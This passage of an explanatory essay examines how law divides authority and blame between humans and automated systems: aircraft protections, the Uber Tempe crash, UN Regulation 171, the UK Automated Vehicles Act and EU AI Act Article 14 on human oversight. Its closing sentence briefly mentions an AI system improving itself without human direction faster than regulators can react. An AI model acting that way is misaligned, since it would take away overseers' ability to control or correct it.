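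According to Shapiro, the Air Force halted the Auto GCAS programme in the 1990s based on accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the evidence and found that it listed accidents without the hours flown. Once he added the hours, the case for the system became clear. Current totals of pilots saved also lack a denominator. To compare Auto GCAS with a car's brakes or an airliner's limits, researchers would need to know how often each system acted, how often it acted needlessly, and how often someone had to counteract it.

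## Who is responsible when the machine takes over

When a machine acting by itself has hurt somebody, courts have to decide who is responsible, and they cannot wait for better statistics. Their decisions affect how much authority companies will give their machines.

Billings took the responsibility of pilots and controllers as fixed and argued that, in fairness, they had to keep the authority. Others take the machine's authority as given and argue that if a car may steer and brake by itself, its maker or operator should answer for what it does while it is driving. Both positions fit the principle that nobody should answer for what they have no authority over. That principle rules out only arrangements in which the machine decides and the person takes the blame.

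That combination can arise without the person noticing. According to Dekker, Billings came across automated systems that limited an air traffic controller's authority without making this obvious to the controller.

The principle seems right about blame, but it is much weaker when responsibility means having to pay for the damage. An employer usually has to pay when a delivery driver injures somebody on the job, even though the employer wasn't driving, and few people find this unfair. A legislature can therefore make a car company or its insurer pay for a crash without deciding that anyone did wrong. It can also spare the driver a conviction and still ensure that the victim is compensated.

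It is also too strict to require "full" authority, the phrase Dekker recalls, before holding someone responsible. A driver who switches on steering assistance in thick fog gives up some control but still deserves blame for that choice.

### Authority without time to use it

Even when a person keeps authority, blaming them may be unfair. Inagaki and Sheridan consider an operator who had "every authority" but too little time to decide and act. They write that it "may not be wise" to blame such a person.

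Operators may have the authority to act without being able to use it. The pilots of the 737 MAX were allowed to cut the power to the stabiliser, but the Lion Air crew did not know what was moving it. Authority is therefore necessary for fair blame but not sufficient. This weakens the human-centred argument from fairness, because a designer can formally meet its requirement with an override that nobody could use in time. Billings would have objected to such a design, since his principles also require the pilot to be informed and involved.

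Having too little time to react does not always excuse a driver. A driver who has two seconds to react because they spent the previous ten reading a message is to blame for looking away. It is harder to say how much blame a driver deserves if they lost concentration because the car had driven well for an hour and they had nothing to do.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its best-known name. The nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

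Elish's cases include Air France Flight 447 and Three Mile Island. At Three Mile Island, the operators had acted on a misleading instrument reading, but newspapers put "human error" in their headlines. Elish points out that this phrase usually means an error by the operator, not the designer.

When US regulators certify an autopilot, they count it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, no certified part has malfunctioned, and only the pilot is left to blame. US rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. The law therefore pairs responsibility with authority, as Billings wanted. Elish objects that automation now has much of the actual control while the pilot still has the responsibility.

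Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the public blamed the computer and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the overdoses came to light slowly, after months of inquiries, and because the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. Moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, widely reported accident in which the operator could see that something was wrong.

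In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Video showed the safety driver looking down until just before the impact, and the local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators then found that Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had also disabled emergency braking by the software, to avoid erratic stops, and had not designed the system to alert the driver. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

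The driver deserved some blame. The investigators concluded that she had been watching her phone, and an attentive driver would probably have seen the pedestrian in time. But Uber had made her the only safeguard, in a job where anyone familiar with research on monitoring would expect attention to lapse. It seems wrong that she alone faced charges.

Elish's concept helps to spot such cases, but not to decide how much blame the operator should get. Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, rather than about legal liability.

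### The Convention on Road Traffic

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, a UN treaty written on the assumption that a person drives, required every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 13 required drivers to have their vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki argued in 2011 that a warning is fully compatible with this rule because the driver still decides what to do, but automatic braking is not, because the machine chooses and carries out the action.

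On a strict reading, the treaty was an obstacle to a device that prevents crashes. European governments read it more loosely, and the EU required automatic emergency braking on new types of heavy lorry from 2013. Japan was more cautious. Its national project on safer cars assumed that the driver must always be in charge, and its guidelines called for systems that follow the driver's intentions and that the driver can override.

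Two amendments have since changed the position. Under a new paragraph in Article 8, which took effect in March 2016, a system that influences driving is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets international technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty therefore requires an override or off switch only for systems that do not meet those rules. It might permit hard protection, which the driver cannot overpower, if the technical rules allowed it.

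The other amendment, Article 34 bis, covers self-driving cars. The UK government (2021) explained that it works by "deeming" the requirement for a driver to be satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system. The system must comply with technical regulations and with the country's own law on its operation. The article took effect on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch government's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*. The later changes recorded in the United Nations' *Acceptance of Amendments to Articles 25 bis and 32* (2024) concern other articles.

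Article 34 bis removes the legal obstacle but does not make the software a driver. Each country must still decide who should be responsible for a crash when nobody was driving.

### UN Regulation 171: confirming a manoeuvre or being told about it

UN Regulation 171 covers cars that steer, accelerate and brake for a driver who must still watch the road. The original version, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect on 22 September 2024. It distinguishes three ways in which a manoeuvre such as a lane change can begin:

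- Driver-initiated: the driver commands it without a prior request from the car.
- Driver-confirmed: the car proposes it and waits for the driver to agree.
- System-initiated: the car gives the driver "sufficient notice to react" and then goes ahead.

A driver-confirmed manoeuvre is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A system-initiated one is roughly level 6, because the car treats silence as agreement. The driver can always override the car by steering, braking or accelerating, and the car may not begin a manoeuvre if it detects that the driver is disengaged.

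The car can therefore have authority to start a manoeuvre, but responsibility "remains with the driver". The drafters accepted that a car might not obey every country's traffic rules when it proposes or starts a manoeuvre, and treated the driver's continued involvement as making up for this. They also accepted that the car can check a driver's hands and eyes but cannot directly detect a wandering mind. The driver is a clear example of a moral crumple zone, because they are supposed to catch the car's mistakes and are held responsible for any they miss, even though nobody can tell whether they are paying attention.

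The regulation does let drivers override the system, using the controls they would reach for anyway. It also requires the car's actions to remain controllable given the driver's likely reaction time, which is close to meeting Inagaki and Sheridan's point. Much depends on the reaction time that approval authorities assume. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs one second longer than the authorities assumed travels another 14 metres before reacting.

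If the driver ignores repeated warnings, the car must bring itself to a stop. So even a regulation that leaves all responsibility with the driver lets the machine take over when the driver does not respond.

The original version of UN R171 mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left their detailed rules blank. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that in 2025 the UN forum that writes the rules removed these mentions to reduce the risk of misinterpretation. By then a newer version existed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes amendments that provide for system-initiated manoeuvres and allow cars to omit reminders to hold the wheel. These amendments have been binding since 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025).

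In June 2026 the forum adopted a further version, which extends system-initiated manoeuvres beyond motorways. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that at a meeting that January, Norway's representative was concerned that it might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group did not answer the question, but said that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety defects.

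The new rules are due to take effect in January 2027, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Mercedes gets approval for assisted driving on city streets*. On 20 November 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced the first German approval under them, for a system that assists drivers on city streets as well as motorways. EU countries may vote on Tesla's supervised driving system on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads.

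Frank Mütze, ETSC's automation specialist, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the car may now overtake without the driver's confirmation while the human stays "100% legally responsible". The objection is morally strong, but the figure overstates the driver's legal responsibility. Regulation 171 governs the approval of vehicles, and national courts can still find a manufacturer partly liable. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone. Tesla contested the verdict.

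### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

In the UK, when a car takes over the driving, responsibility for how it drives passes from the person to a company. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must then answer to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving while the car is driving itself. They remain responsible for other duties, such as insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts.

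The user-in-charge loses the immunity if the car asks them to take over and they do not do so within a set period. The car must still be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond. This resembles the request that Inagaki and Sheridan ranked highest, in which the car keeps control and seeks safety. For vehicles without a user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

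The Act shifts some kinds of responsibility away from the driver more fully than others. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation. But nobody replaces the driver as the person a court could convict of dangerous driving. The main criminal penalties for the company are for hiding or misstating safety information. This arrangement is defensible if prevention matters more than punishment, though some victims' families may disagree.

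Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government plans to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027. As of late 2026, the immunity therefore does not yet protect people in ordinary private cars.

Once it applies, the driver will be legally responsible for a lane change in a car approved under Regulation 171, which the driver must supervise, but the company will be responsible for the same lane change in a self-driving car. This gives manufacturers a reason to sell a very capable car as one that only assists the driver, because the customer then bears more of the risk.

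On 24 June 2026 the UN forum also adopted international technical rules requiring self-driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). That report gives the expected start as about a month away, whereas The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. January seems more likely, since countries had six months to object to the 2025 amendments to Regulation 171.

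### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies far beyond vehicles. Its Article 14 concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess whether someone should get credit. Their makers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the risk, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
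- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but it does for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

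These duties fall on companies, not the overseer. The maker must build in the means of oversight, and the organisation that uses the system must assign people with the necessary training and authority. This gives the overseer some protection against becoming a crumple zone. But Article 14 does not settle who pays or takes the blame when oversight fails. A revised EU product liability directive, which covers software, will help settle who pays. For products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, injured people can claim from the maker of a defective AI system without proving negligence.

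Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety rules, but the EU must take it into account when updating those rules.

### Approving, stopping or supervising

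These laws all concern human control, but they ask different things of the person:

| Rule | Approve each act? | Be able to stop it? | Supervise? | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 171, driver-confirmed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly the driver |
| Regulation 171, system-initiated | No | Yes | Yes | Mainly the driver |
| UK Act, car driving itself | No | Only if there is a user-in-charge | No, but must respond to a request to take over | Company or licensed operator, with the insurer paying |
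| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only for some biometric identification | Yes | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Left to other laws |

Approving an action gives the clearest ground for holding a person responsible, if they had time to think about it. The power to stop a machine is enough for slow processes, such as sorting job applications, where the overseer can reverse a decision the next day. It is a much weaker ground in a lane change that takes a few seconds. Supervision alone is the weakest, because it requires continuous attention, which people are bad at, and gives them nothing to decide until something goes wrong.

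On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

"Control" here most plausibly means that people decide where machines may act alone and can withdraw that permission. It cannot mean approving each act, since that would forbid automatic emergency braking, or constant supervision, since Britain's own 2024 Act allows cars that nobody is monitoring. A passenger in a driverless taxi controls none of its turns, but a regulator can suspend the operator's licence after a series of bad ones. That kind of control works over weeks or months, which suits taxis, whose mistakes happen one at a time, better than the danger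 Burnham warned about, an AI system that improves itself without human direction and might not leave regulators that much time.
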